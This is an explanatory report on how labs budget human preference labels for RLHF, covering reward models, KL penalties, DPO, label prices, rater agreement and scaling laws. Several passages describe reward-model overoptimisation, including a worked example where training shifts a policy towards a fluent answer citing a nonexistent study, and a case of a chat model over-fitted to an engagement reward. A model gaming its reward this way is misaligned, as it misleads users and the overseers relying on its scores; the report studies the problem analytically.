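# Budgeting human feedback: when to buy new preference labels and when to rely on cautious training, AI feedback or old data

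## How preference labels train a model, and the choice a lab faces

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large body of writing, which makes it fluent but does not teach it to follow instructions. They teach it to do so in further training, called post-training, which includes RLHF. The data for RLHF are preference labels, each of which is a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

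Labs collect comparisons rather than scores because people make comparisons more reliably. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, found that people struggled to score answers consistently on an absolute scale. In synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

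Labels cost money and take weeks to arrive, and each applies to answers from a particular version of the model. A lab with a fixed budget has to decide how many to buy and how to train with what it has.

### From a label to a trained model

Suppose the prompt is "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" The lab samples two answers from its current model and shows them to a labeller. Answer A is a correct but bare sentence. Answer B explains the loss of chlorophyll clearly. The labeller picks B, and the lab stores the prompt, both answers and the choice.

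The model that produced these answers has usually been trained on some answers that people wrote. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose method much later work follows. Working with 40 contractors, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that needed no labels. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

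A label records only that B beat A. To train on it, the lab needs a number for any answer at all, and it gets one from a reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single score in place of the next word. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers B to A as

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(B) − r(A))

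where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only differences count: adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it gives high probability to the choices people made. For each label, the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the reward model initially scores A one point above B, the label in favour of B produces a loss of 1.31. Once B leads by a point, the loss is 0.31. The adjustment also shifts the scores of similar answers to other prompts, which makes the method affordable. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million sampled answers, and for their simpler tasks 5,000 human comparisons were enough to fit the reward model.

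The last step trains the language model itself, here called the policy, which defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and raises the probability of the answers that score well.

### The KL penalty

With no restraint, this step would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers whose high score is a mistake. Labs therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

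maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy π, E is the average over both, and β sets the price of distance. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for one prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

To compute the KL divergence, we divide each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, take the logarithm, and average over the answers the new policy gives. The result is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

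The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Multiplying each reference probability by the exponentiated reward and dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products, gives probabilities that add up to one.

Now add a third answer to the example. C is fluent and well laid out, and it cites a study that does not exist. Say the reference policy gives A with probability 0.60, B with 0.38 and C with 0.02, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. The products are 0.60, 1.03 and 0.40, so the new probabilities are 0.295, 0.508 and 0.197. The divergence is

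0.295 · log(0.295/0.60) + 0.508 · log(0.508/0.38) + 0.197 · log(0.197/0.02)

or −0.21 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.39 nats. The largest term belongs to C, which has become about ten times likelier.

A lab can fix β and accept the resulting divergence. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, gives β as 0.01 for the two smaller sizes and 0.005 for the larger ones. Alternatively, a lab can set a target divergence and adjust β to reach it. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above target and lowered it when the divergence was below. The KL budget, K, is the largest divergence that training allows. Setting a KL budget is a form of conservatism, meaning any training rule that keeps the policy near answers the labels give information about.

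Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. They rearranged the closed-form solution so that the score of an answer equals β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only score differences, so that term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

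loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

This works because the policy already encodes the difference in scores. In the example, the log ratio under the β = 1 policy is 0.29 for B and −0.71 for A, and the difference is exactly the one point by which B outscored A. A lab can minimise the DPO loss with ordinary supervised training on stored labels, which is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute. But in this basic form, training never uses answers from the new policy.

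### Why labels lose value

The lab fits its reward model to answers from one version of the model, and training then moves the policy away from that version. In the example, the reference policy gives C twice in a hundred answers, so only about four of 100 pairs sampled from it compare C with a different answer. If C wins all four because nobody checked the citation, its score ends up far too high. Training with β = 0.5 then produces a policy that gives C 70% of the time, even though C's score has the least evidence behind it.

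Coverage is how well the labelled answers represent those the target policy would give. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measure it by dividing an answer's probability under the target policy by its probability under the distribution that supplied the labelled answers. They take the largest such ratio over all prompts and answers, so a low number means good coverage. If the labelled answers came from the reference policy, the number is about 10 for the β = 1 policy and 35 for the β = 0.5 policy. For a policy that always answers C, it is 50.

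Poor coverage opens the way to overoptimisation: training so hard against an imperfect reward model that its score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Suppose the scores for A and B are right, but C's true quality is 0, no better than A's. As β falls, the example runs like this (figures rounded):

| β | A | B | C | Average reward-model score | Average true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
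| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 2.35 | 0.24 | 2.27 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.91 |

The reward-model score climbs in every row. True quality peaks near β = 1 and then collapses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced the same rise and fall under controlled conditions. Measuring true quality with people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and treated its score, the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs with this model, trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised against them. The gold reward rose at first and later declined.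 The 6-billion-parameter model is more consistent than real labellers because it always labels the answer with the higher gold score as the better one.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's production social chat models, which the team optimised for user engagement. In 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's answers above those of the previous version. Successful versions had typically won 50 to 65%. On internal traffic version 12 won only 43.7%, and in the live test engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated a win rate of 65% as a ceiling. Engagement is narrower than quality, but the pattern is the same as in the table.

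The same project shows how quickly labels go out of date. A reward model fitted to labels up to late September 2024 agreed with labellers on 72.5% of static chat pairs from its own batch. Its accuracy fell to 56 to 58% on the October, November and December batches, where chance is 50%. Adding each new batch to the training data brought accuracy on that batch back to 72% or more. User traffic and the policy both changed over those months, so the policy's changes may not explain the whole drop.

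While training Llama 2, Meta found that reward-model accuracy could fall quickly as the chat model changed, so it gathered new labels on the latest version before each round of tuning, over 1.4 million comparisons in all. Labels on answers sampled from the current policy are called fresh labels, and how much they add depends on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training on a summarisation task, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained only on labels on the starting model's answers. On the simpler task of continuing a text in a given style, the two approaches did equally well.

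### The budget problem

Fresh labels repair coverage, but no lab can buy them without limit: Lambert puts the outlay on human data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The decision has four parts. Given a fixed sum, a lab chooses

- how many fresh labels to buy from people;
- how large a KL budget K to allow;
- how many labels to take from AI feedback, in which a language model does the judging;
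- how much old data to keep.

The lab aims to maximize the trained policy's expected gold reward without exceeding its budget.

The three answers show how these choices depend on one another. With the faulty score for C, average true quality cannot exceed 0.51 at any β, so a cautious lab stops near β = 1. Another lab pays for labels on pairs sampled from the β = 0.5 policy. About 42 in every 100 of those pairs compare C with a different answer, up from four before. If the new labels bring C's score down to its true value of 0, the lab can lower β much further, and quality rises towards 1, the value of always answering B. A tight KL budget requires no spending on labels, but here the cautious lab gives up about half of the attainable quality.

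AI feedback helps in this example only if the judging model detects the invented study. Otherwise, more AI labels reinforce the error. The old labels are still reliable for comparing A with B, but they contain almost no information about C.

### Where preference labels still matter

Much post-training now uses no preference labels. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes such rewards as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. These checks still apply however far the policy moves, though badly written ones can have loopholes. Some developers also drop the KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that training without the penalty raised an open NVIDIA model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering test, from 86.9% to 92.1%.

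Preference labels are useful when there is no right answer to check against. *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's RLHF Book, gives the examples of choosing the better of two poems, the clearer explanation or the kinder tone.

Developers who published their training recipes in 2026 made different choices about how to budget human feedback. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) with reinforcement learning in 21 environments, from mathematics to tool use, followed by a separate RLHF stage. The reward model for that stage used public preference datasets and some newly collected human labels. NVIDIA collected new preference data again for the next generation, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

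*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses no new labels because its developers trained against an existing open reward model. They had to leave instruction-following and agentic prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably judge answers to prompts with complex constraints. DeepSeek moved furthest towards AI feedback. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with the language model itself, which judges answers against written rubrics. People still supply a small, varied set of annotations.

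## What a label costs and how much information it carries

A preference label from a crowdworker costs about a dollar. One from an AI judge costs one or two cents, and training a small model on one label of either kind costs a small fraction of a cent. These prices all depend on assumptions, so a lab should check them against its own quotes.

*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $0.50 to $1.00 per human-labelled example, taken from papers published in 2021 and 2024. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, based on a 2022 project by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic. That project spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers and collected about 39,000 items according to its paper, or 45,000 according to the public release, which works out to about $1.30 to $1.55 per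 item. This figure covers only labour, and it is only a loose guide to the price of one comparison because the items were conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers.

Banerjee and colleagues measured the price of AI labels. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote each conversation and two candidate answers. A 32-billion-parameter judge compared the answers 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority vote became the label. At commercial rates, the whole process cost 1.02 cents per pair for general helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation. A human label at $1.30 costs 67 to 127 times as much, even though only the AI price includes writing the answers.

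Expert labels are harder to price because their cost depends on the expert's wage and the time each label takes. If a lawyer earns $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes to compare two draft contracts, each label costs $25. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 per expert item. That figure is not a vendor's quote, and they apply it to training problems with checkable answers, not to comparisons.

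Training on a label costs far less than buying it, at least for small models. Wang and colleagues used their own run times and cloud prices to estimate compute at $0.00002 per example for supervised training of a 1-billion-parameter model and $0.0003 for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter one. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. At the higher rate, one training run on 100,000 labels costs $30 and 100 runs cost $3,000, while the labels cost $130,000 at $1.30 each.

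Training a large model with reinforcement learning costs much more in compute, because the model has to generate many long answers to each prompt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed suppliers and buyers of training tasks for the research group Epoch AI, cite an estimate of about $2,400 in compute per task.

| Item | Price ($) | Number that $10,000 buys | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd label | 0.50–1.00 | 10,000–20,000 | Wang and colleagues, 2026, from papers of 2021 and 2024 |
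| Crowd label, labour only | 1.30–1.55 | 6,500–7,700 | Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, from costs reported in 2022 |
| Expert item (assumed) | 100 | 100 | Zhu and Kang, undated, on spending in 2024 |
| AI label, helpfulness | 0.0102 | 980,000 | Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 |
| AI label, summarisation | 0.0194 | 515,000 | Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 |
| Training compute per example, 1–8 billion parameters | 0.00002–0.0003 | 33–500 million | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |

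### What the unit price leaves out

Labs usually buy human labels through a vendor, and the contract adds its own costs. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes the process. The lab and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including how to treat awkward cases. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks.

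The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the lab expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. A team without a working training pipeline may not reach that point, and will then have to keep accepting labels on outputs from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks labs have probably spent millions of dollars on preference datasets that they never used in a final model.

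Vendors favour large budgets and well-known customers, so a newcomer with a small order may struggle to get data quickly, though Lambert gives no minimum order. Labs have to book weeks ahead for work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding. Vendors often discount the first batches, so the price of a pilot is a poor guide to later prices. Some vendors have delivered only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

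A lab can fold these costs into one figure:

price per usable label = (labels bought × unit price + fixed costs) / labels kept

Suppose writing instructions, checking quality and managing the vendor cost $40,000 in staff time, and the lab discards 20% of the labels it receives. If it buys 100,000 labels at $1.30 each, each usable label costs $2.13. If it buys 5,000 at the same price, each usable label costs $11.63. Most of that $11.63 is fixed costs, so a small order of human labels can cost several times the advertised price. AI labels also need instructions and checks, but discarding a bad batch costs little.

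### The annotation market in 2026

Vendors charge their share on top of the labour cost. One such vendor is Mercor, a three-year-old company whose contractors produce and grade training material. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published in July 2026, reported that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. Foundation model developers supplied 91% of the first-half revenue.

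*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% next year. If two-thirds of the price goes to contractors, $1.30 of labour would cost a customer about $1.95. Mercor sells mostly specialist work, so a vendor of simple comparisons may keep a different share.

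Investors expect the business to keep growing. In November 2026, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. The round included a purchase of employees' shares, and *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) notes that the company has not disclosed how much of the money is new capital. Foody plans to spend it on research, evaluations and training environments.

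Spending has moved towards training environments and rubrics. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an account of Chinese data companies, describes how the work changed from labelling images to choosing the better of several answers, and later to writing tasks and the rules for grading them. Experts may write 40 or 50 criteria for a single task, and sometimes more than 100.

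Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, told Kantrowitz (2026) that more than half of its training work now involves reinforcement learning. Mercor and Surge AI, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now also sell environments, according to Barber and Denain.

Each of these products costs far more than a comparison. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. In China, 硅星人 reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. Buyers there have begun to calculate the return on such data by training with and without it, and they drop suppliers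 whose data is disorderly.

None of these revenue figures separates comparisons from other work, so we can't tell from them whether labs are buying fewer preference labels. The $500,000 in Lambert's example would pay for either about 385,000 labels at $1.30 each or between 250 and 2,500 training tasks.

### Whether labels cost more than compute

Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as the compute for training leading models. They divided the revenue of vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox by the training cost of models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. If that ratio were right, a lab looking for savings should start with its labels.

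The two totals do not cover the same activity. A vendor's revenue comes from all its customers and products, whether or not they contributed to those models. According to Zhu and Kang's footnotes, the compute total includes only final training runs and leaves out the experiments before them.

Those experiments cost much more than the final runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that final runs took 9.6% of it. Epoch AI built the OpenAI estimate from press reports. For two smaller Chinese developers, Denain and Wu used stock-market filings and put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. If final runs made up a similar share at the developers in Zhu and Kang's sample, counting all research and development compute would lower the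 ratio from 3.1 to between 0.3 and 0.7.

Scale AI's revenue in 2024 was about $870 million, and 硅星人, citing Forbes, reports about $1.2 billion for Surge AI. Their combined revenue from all customers was less than half of what OpenAI alone spent on research compute.

In one of Zhu and Kang's two examples, MiniMax trained its M1 model on about 140,000 samples with $500,000 of compute. At the assumed $100 per sample, human labelling would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. But MiniMax did not report what it paid for the data, and $14 million is about a tenth of the $141 million that Denain and Wu report for its research compute over four quarters. The other example, SkyRL-SQL, is a small project that used $360 of compute and 600 annotations, which Zhu and Kang value at $60,000. Even at $1 each, those annotations would cost more than the compute.

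Zhu and Kang's growth figure is weaker. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs rose 1.3-fold. They acknowledge that most of the rise in labelling costs comes from Mercor's growth from a very small base, and they do not expect it to continue. The 88-fold figure is implausible for the whole market, because if the combined 2024 revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI had grown that much, the two would have earned only about $24 million in 2023.

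Human labels usually cost far more than compute in a single training run on a small model, as the figures from Wang and colleagues also show, but compute costs more across a large developer's whole research programme.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate that paying people to write all of a model's pre-training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, though no developer does this.

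### From price to information

Labels that cost the same can differ greatly in how often they are right. A lab can compare them by measuring how often raters agree, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Suppose that each rater picks the truly better answer with probability q, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

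a = q² + (1 − q)²

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2q − 1)²

A real label carries roughly 2a − 1 times as much information as a perfect one. Suppose the reward model has to learn a weak pattern, such as that explanations with an example are better 55% of the time, a lead of five points over chance. Rater errors multiply that lead by 2q − 1, so with q = 0.755 it falls to about 2.5 points. The number of labels needed to detect a lead is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the lab needs 1/(2q − 1)², or 3.8, times as many labels as it would with perfect labels. Each real label is therefore worth about 0.26 of a perfect one.

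| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of each | Value of one label (perfect = 1) | Cost of one perfect label's worth at $1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.20 | $6.50 |
| 63% | 75% | 0.26 | $5.00 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.60 | $2.17 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.80 | $1.63 |

The first three rates come from real data. Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% agreement for Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness labels. When two of them each labelled the same set of comparisons, they agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summarisation. A label at 80% agreement is worth about 2.3 times one at 63%, so a lab that pays $1.30 for the less reliable label should be willing to pay up to $3.00 for the better one. Measured in bits, the better label carries 0.49 and the less reliable one 0.20, a ratio of 2.5, so the result depends little on the choice of measure.

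Cohen's κ corrects the agreement rate a for chance, and equals 2a − 1 when each option wins half the time. Banerjee and colleagues report κ of 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.21 for summarisation, close to the 0.60 and 0.20 in the table.

Their agreement rates come from only 50 comparisons per task, so the true rate behind the 80% could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. That would make a label worth between 1.5 and 3.2 times one at 63%. A lab can measure a rate near 63% to within about five points by having two people label each of 360 pairs, and the extra labels cost around $470.

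Beyond such a sample, labelling a pair more than once is usually a poor use of money. When three raters who agree with one another 63% of the time decide by majority, they are right 85% of the time, so their joint label is worth 0.49 of a perfect one. For the same price, three single labels on different pairs are worth 0.78 of a perfect label in total. Repeat labels make more sense when new pairs are scarce or when the lab needs a small, very reliable test set.

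If two raters differ in accuracy, 2a − 1 equals the product of their values of 2q − 1. With three raters, the agreement rate for each pair is enough to work out each rater's accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues compared their two human raters with the AI judge they used for evaluation. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one person on 72% of comparisons and with the other on 76%. Solving for the three raters gives label values of 0.51 and 0.71 for the people and 0.38 for the judge. On summarisation, the same calculation gives 0.35 and 0.11 for the people and 0.90 for the judge. Fifty comparisons are too few to trust this reversal, but it suggests that people are not always more accurate than an AI judge.

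Suppose an AI judge produces labels at 1.02 cents each, and each carries 0.38 times as much information as a perfect label. Getting as much information as one perfect label provides would then cost 2.7 cents, against $2.17 with human labels at 80% agreement. With a price gap this wide, random errors rarely make human labels the better purchase. But buying more labels does not average out errors that the judge repeats, and the only way to measure how much those errors harm the trained model is to compare models trained on each kind of label at equal spending.

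### When agreement misleads

Raters who make the same mistakes agree more often than their accuracy justifies. Lambert lists several habits that raters share. They favour longer answers and certain formatting, give too much weight to how an answer begins, and reward flattery. Two people who always choose the longer answer agree every time, but they are right only when the longer answer is better.

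Repeated votes from one AI judge are an extreme case of this problem. In Banerjee and colleagues' work, an average of 91.9% of the labelling judge's votes on helpfulness matched its majority choice. This measures how stable the judge is, but a stable judge can be wrong in the same way every time.

Agreement also overstates information when one side wins most comparisons, because two raters will then often agree by chance, so κ is the safer figure. Two AI judges in the same study agreed on 84% of helpfulness comparisons, which would give a κ of 0.68 if chance agreement were 50%, but the actual κ was 0.44.

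Agreement between raters also depends on how hard the pairs are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model noisy labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a rater's accuracy rises with the gap in quality between two answers. Under this formula, two raters agree 61% of the time when the gap is one point, 79% when it is two and 96% when it is four. A vendor could therefore report higher agreement simply because it received easier pairs.

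A lab also learns less from easy pairs about how far apart two scores are. Under Bradley-Terry, the information a label carries about the gap is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.018 for a gap of four points. A label on the even match carries 14 times as much information, although raters agree on it only half the time. A lab should therefore compare vendors on the same pairs. If those pairs are closely matched, the ratio of the vendors' values of 2a − 1 is a good guide to how much more information one vendor's labels carry about the gap.

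The calculation fails most seriously when people disagree because they want different things. Suppose 70% of users prefer a short answer and 30% a detailed one, and every rater reports their own preference correctly. Two randomly chosen raters agree 58% of the time, so the formula gives each label a value of 0.16. Yet 1,000 labels from different people would measure the 70% share to within three points. If the lab instructed its raters to prefer short answers, agreement would rise to nearly 100%, but the data would no longer show that 30% of users want detailed ones.

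Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* treats it as an open question whether disagreement is noise or signal. A lab can get some evidence by showing the same people the same pairs again after a delay. People will match their own earlier choices about as often as they match other people's if the disagreement comes from random mistakes, and far more often if it comes from taste. The test is imperfect because some people will remember what they chose and because, as Lambert notes, preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed. But where people are much more consistent with themselves than with one another, paying for higher agreement may mainly select raters with similar tastes.

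## How hard to optimise with a given number of labels

Once a lab has its labels, it has to choose the KL budget K. Setting K too low wastes some of the information the lab paid for, while setting it too high leads to overoptimisation.

### The first scaling laws

Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward changes with K in their simulated setup. They optimised against each reward model by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the lab keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Best-of-N leaves the model itself unchanged. But the answers it keeps follow a different distribution from the reference policy's, so it too has a KL divergence. The usual formula is

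K = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for N = 60,000. A proof in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) establishes that the true divergence never exceeds this figure.

Writing d for √K, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward over the reference policy followed

gain = d(a − b · d) for best-of-N

gain = d(a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

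where the constants a and b depend on the reward model. While K is small, the best-of-N gain is close to a√K, so four times the divergence brings about twice the gain. As K grows, the subtracted term takes over, and beyond d = a/(2b) the gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with N up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward.

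The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same K.

Gao and colleagues found that more labels gave higher gold reward, but no equally simple formula described how the coefficients a and b changed with the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 labels didn't help, while training once on 8,000 different labels did. From these results, a lab that doubled its labels would know that it could optimise harder, but couldn't calculate how much harder.

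### Training as selection among labelled answers

Aouad and colleagues derive a law that includes both K and the number of comparisons, M. Their theory treats training as a problem of picking one answer from many:

- There is a large universe of possible answers. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- Each prompt makes any given answer admissible, meaning a candidate reply, with probability p.
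- The lab buys labels on M pairs of answers. It picks the pairs without knowing their rewards or which answers future prompts will admit.
- When a prompt arrives, the trained policy uses the labels to choose among the admissible answers. The reference policy chooses without any information about rewards, so its average reward is μ.

The gain is the trained policy's average gold reward minus μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that

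gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The quantity p represents how well labels generalise from one prompt to another. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so an average prompt has at most 2pM labelled candidates. With 10,000 labels, that is 200 candidates if p = 0.01 but only two if p = 0.0001. Because p and M enter the bound only as a product, dividing p by ten has the same effect on the bound as dividing the number of labels by ten. This use of p is a simplification, since real answers rarely fit two prompts word for word and a real reward model generalises by recognising features that answers share.

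The first half of the proof shows that K nats can buy a gain of at most σ√(2K). It uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times the chosen answer's reward above μ, where t is any positive number. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward, so its answer is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, and the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing through by t gives

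gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Raising average quality by one standard deviation therefore requires K to be at least 0.5 nats, two standard deviations at least 2 nats, and three at least 4.5. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves an upper bound of the same √K form for any reward whose extreme values are about as rare as a normal distribution's, or rarer.

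The second half bounds the gain using the number of labelled answers instead of K. Because rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about answers outside the compared pairs, and picking such an answer gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best admissible labelled answer. For that answer, e^(t · best gain) is at most the sum of e^(t · gain) over all the labelled candidates. That sum averages at most 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2), and adding 1 covers the option of picking an unlabelled answer. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Minimising over t again gives a ceiling of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both ceilings hold, so the lower one applies.

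### How close a lab can get to the ceiling

A second theorem shows that the ceiling is not far too high. The lab takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks all of the answers. When a prompt arrives, the policy draws a random group of up to e^K admissible answers from the ranked set and picks the best. Picking the best of s answers costs at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. For large K and M, the gain from this procedure approaches

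σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))})

The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so in the limit the result falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most √2.

The gap is wider at practical numbers of labels. The theorem applies only when p√(2M) is at least 4, which requires at least 80,000 labels for p = 0.01. At 100,000 labels, the large-budget formula gives a gain of 1.73σ, while the ceiling is 3.90σ. The theorem guarantees a gain much smaller than 1.73σ, because its constant is less than 0.1.

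Random labelling errors lower the ceiling only slightly. If labellers err as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, the lab can rank each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, and the gain still grows in the same way, with a smaller constant. The main effect of noise is that the lab needs more labels before the law applies. A lab could roughly adjust for noise by counting each label as a fraction of a perfect one, though the theorem does not prove this adjustment. If raters agree 63% of the time, each label counts as about 0.26 of a perfect label, so 100,000 labels would count as 26,000. For p = 0.01, that lowers the ceiling by 9%, from 3.90σ to 3.54σ.

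### What more labels are worth

The two ceilings meet at K = log(1 + 2pM). Below this point the KL budget sets the limit, and above it extra divergence cannot raise the ceiling. The table gives the figures for p = 0.01, assuming labels cost $1.30 each.

| Labels | Labelled candidates per prompt | Useful KL budget (nats) | Ceiling on gain | Total cost | Cost of each extra 0.1σ since the row above |
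|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.47σ | $1,300 | – |
| 10,000 | 200 | 5.3 | 3.26σ | $13,000 | $1,500 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 7.6 | 3.90σ | $130,000 | $18,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 9.9 | 4.45σ | $1,300,000 | $212,000 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels raises the ceiling by 0.64σ, or about 20%. If the spread of quality among answers stayed the same, a policy that was 0.64σ better would win about 68% of comparisons with the old one. This improvement is worthwhile, but the extra 90,000 labels cost $117,000, and the next improvement of similar size costs ten times as much. Another 1,000 labels raise the ceiling by 0.03σ for a lab that already has 10,000, but by only 0.0025σ for one that has 100,000.

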